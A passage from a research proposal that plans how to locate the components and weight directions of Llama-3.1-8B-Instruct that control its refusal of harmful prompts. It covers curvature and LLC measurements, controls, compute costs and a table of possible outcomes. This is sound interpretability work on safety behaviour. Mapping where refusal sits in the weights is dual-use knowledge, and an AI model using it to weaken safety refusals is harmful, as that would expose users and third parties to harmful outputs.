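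Larger components may score higher on every measure, so the researchers should also report attention and feed-forward blocks separately. They should then repeat the comparison after adjusting for how much changing each component affects the wording part of the loss on held-out matched prompts.

#### Testing directions

Within each component, the researchers would compare five directions of each of five kinds: the stiffest on harmful prompts, the stiffest on harmful prompts relative to general text, the stiffest on general text, random directions, and random mixtures of the harmful prompts' gradients. They would step forward and backward along each direction, keeping every step the same length and inside the region. A random direction among 176 million weights will change almost nothing, so having a larger effect than one means little. The random mixtures are a fairer comparison because they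 lie in the space that affects refusal on the measured prompts.

#### Repeats

Each of five repeats would use new random seeds and new prompts and leave out a different category of harm. The prompts should come from several collections, because prompt sets from the same collection can give similar results for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Li and colleagues propose three requirements for a safety region. Changing it should change safety behavior, other abilities should stay intact, and different prompt sets should identify the same region. The unseen prompts test the first requirement, though small weight changes can test only a weak form of it. The matched harmless prompts test the second, and the repeats test the third.

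A component with a negative result could still matter to safety behavior, because small changes can miss redundant components. Comparing the ranking with a circuit found by other means would provide an independent check. *SafeEvo* extracted circuits that contained less than 1 percent of a model's parameters and refused every harmful query in a new dataset. A similar circuit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could serve as the reference for this comparison, as the bracket circuit did for Pythia-1B.

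### Cost

The table counts forward passes for one repeat on the Instruct model. Each text takes three passes per weight change, because the region requires checks at full, half and quarter distance.

| Step | Weight changes | Texts per change | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimates (64 components, 3 prompt sets, 3 temperatures, 128 draws) | 73,728 | 250 | 55.3 million |
| Component test (64 components, 2 radii, 128 draws) | 16,384 | 650 | 31.9 million |
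| Direction test (64 components, 25 directions, both signs) | 3,200 | 650 | 6.2 million |

The total is about 93 million passes. Changing one layer doesn't affect the layers before it, so storing the outputs of those earlier layers roughly halves the work, to the equivalent of 47 million full passes. The gradients add only about 51,000 forward and backward passes, even if the researchers recompute them for each component to save memory. For one feed-forward block, 200 gradients take up about 141 gigabytes of memory.

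At 100 tokens per text, a forward pass through eight billion weights takes about 1.6 trillion operations. Five repeats would then take about $3.7\times10^{20}$ operations. Repeating only the LLC estimates on the base model would add about 60 percent.

On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, both models together would take about 400 GPU-hours. But 16-bit rounding could obscure the smallest changes, and Ji and colleagues used at least 32-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, at a tenth of the speed, the experiment would take about 4,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly twice as many as the reward-model study used to compute its susceptibilities, though it ran them on newer GPUs. A pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and about 1.2 billion weights, would take around 300 GPU-hours in 32-bit arithmetic.

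### Possible outcomes

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The LLC predicts refusal changes better than harmful-prompt Fisher curvature, and both beat average-data curvature | The shape of the loss beyond curvature carries information about refusal, and the LLC is worth its extra cost |
| The LLC and harmful-prompt Fisher curvature tie, and both beat average-data curvature | Restricting the data helps, but the cheaper Fisher calculation is enough |
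| All three tie | The components that affect refusal are the ones that affect everything, so harmful prompts add little at this level |
| Harmful-prompt scores work on held-out prompts from the measured categories but not on the unseen category | The measurement finds weights tied to particular subjects |
| Components score high on refused harmful prompts but low on wrongly refused ones | The measurement reflects a response to harmful content more than refusing itself |
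| The advantage disappears after adjusting for changes on matched harmless prompts | The components are generally sensitive and not specific to refusal |
| Directions predict refusal changes but component scores do not | Refusal depends on specific combinations of weights inside many components |
| Rankings differ widely between repeats | The estimates are too unstable to locate anything, whatever a single repeat suggests |

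Several of these could occur together. Based on the results from Pythia-1B, the LLC and harmful-prompt Fisher curvature would most likely tie in the main comparison. It is much harder to guess whether either would beat average-data curvature on an unseen category of harm.
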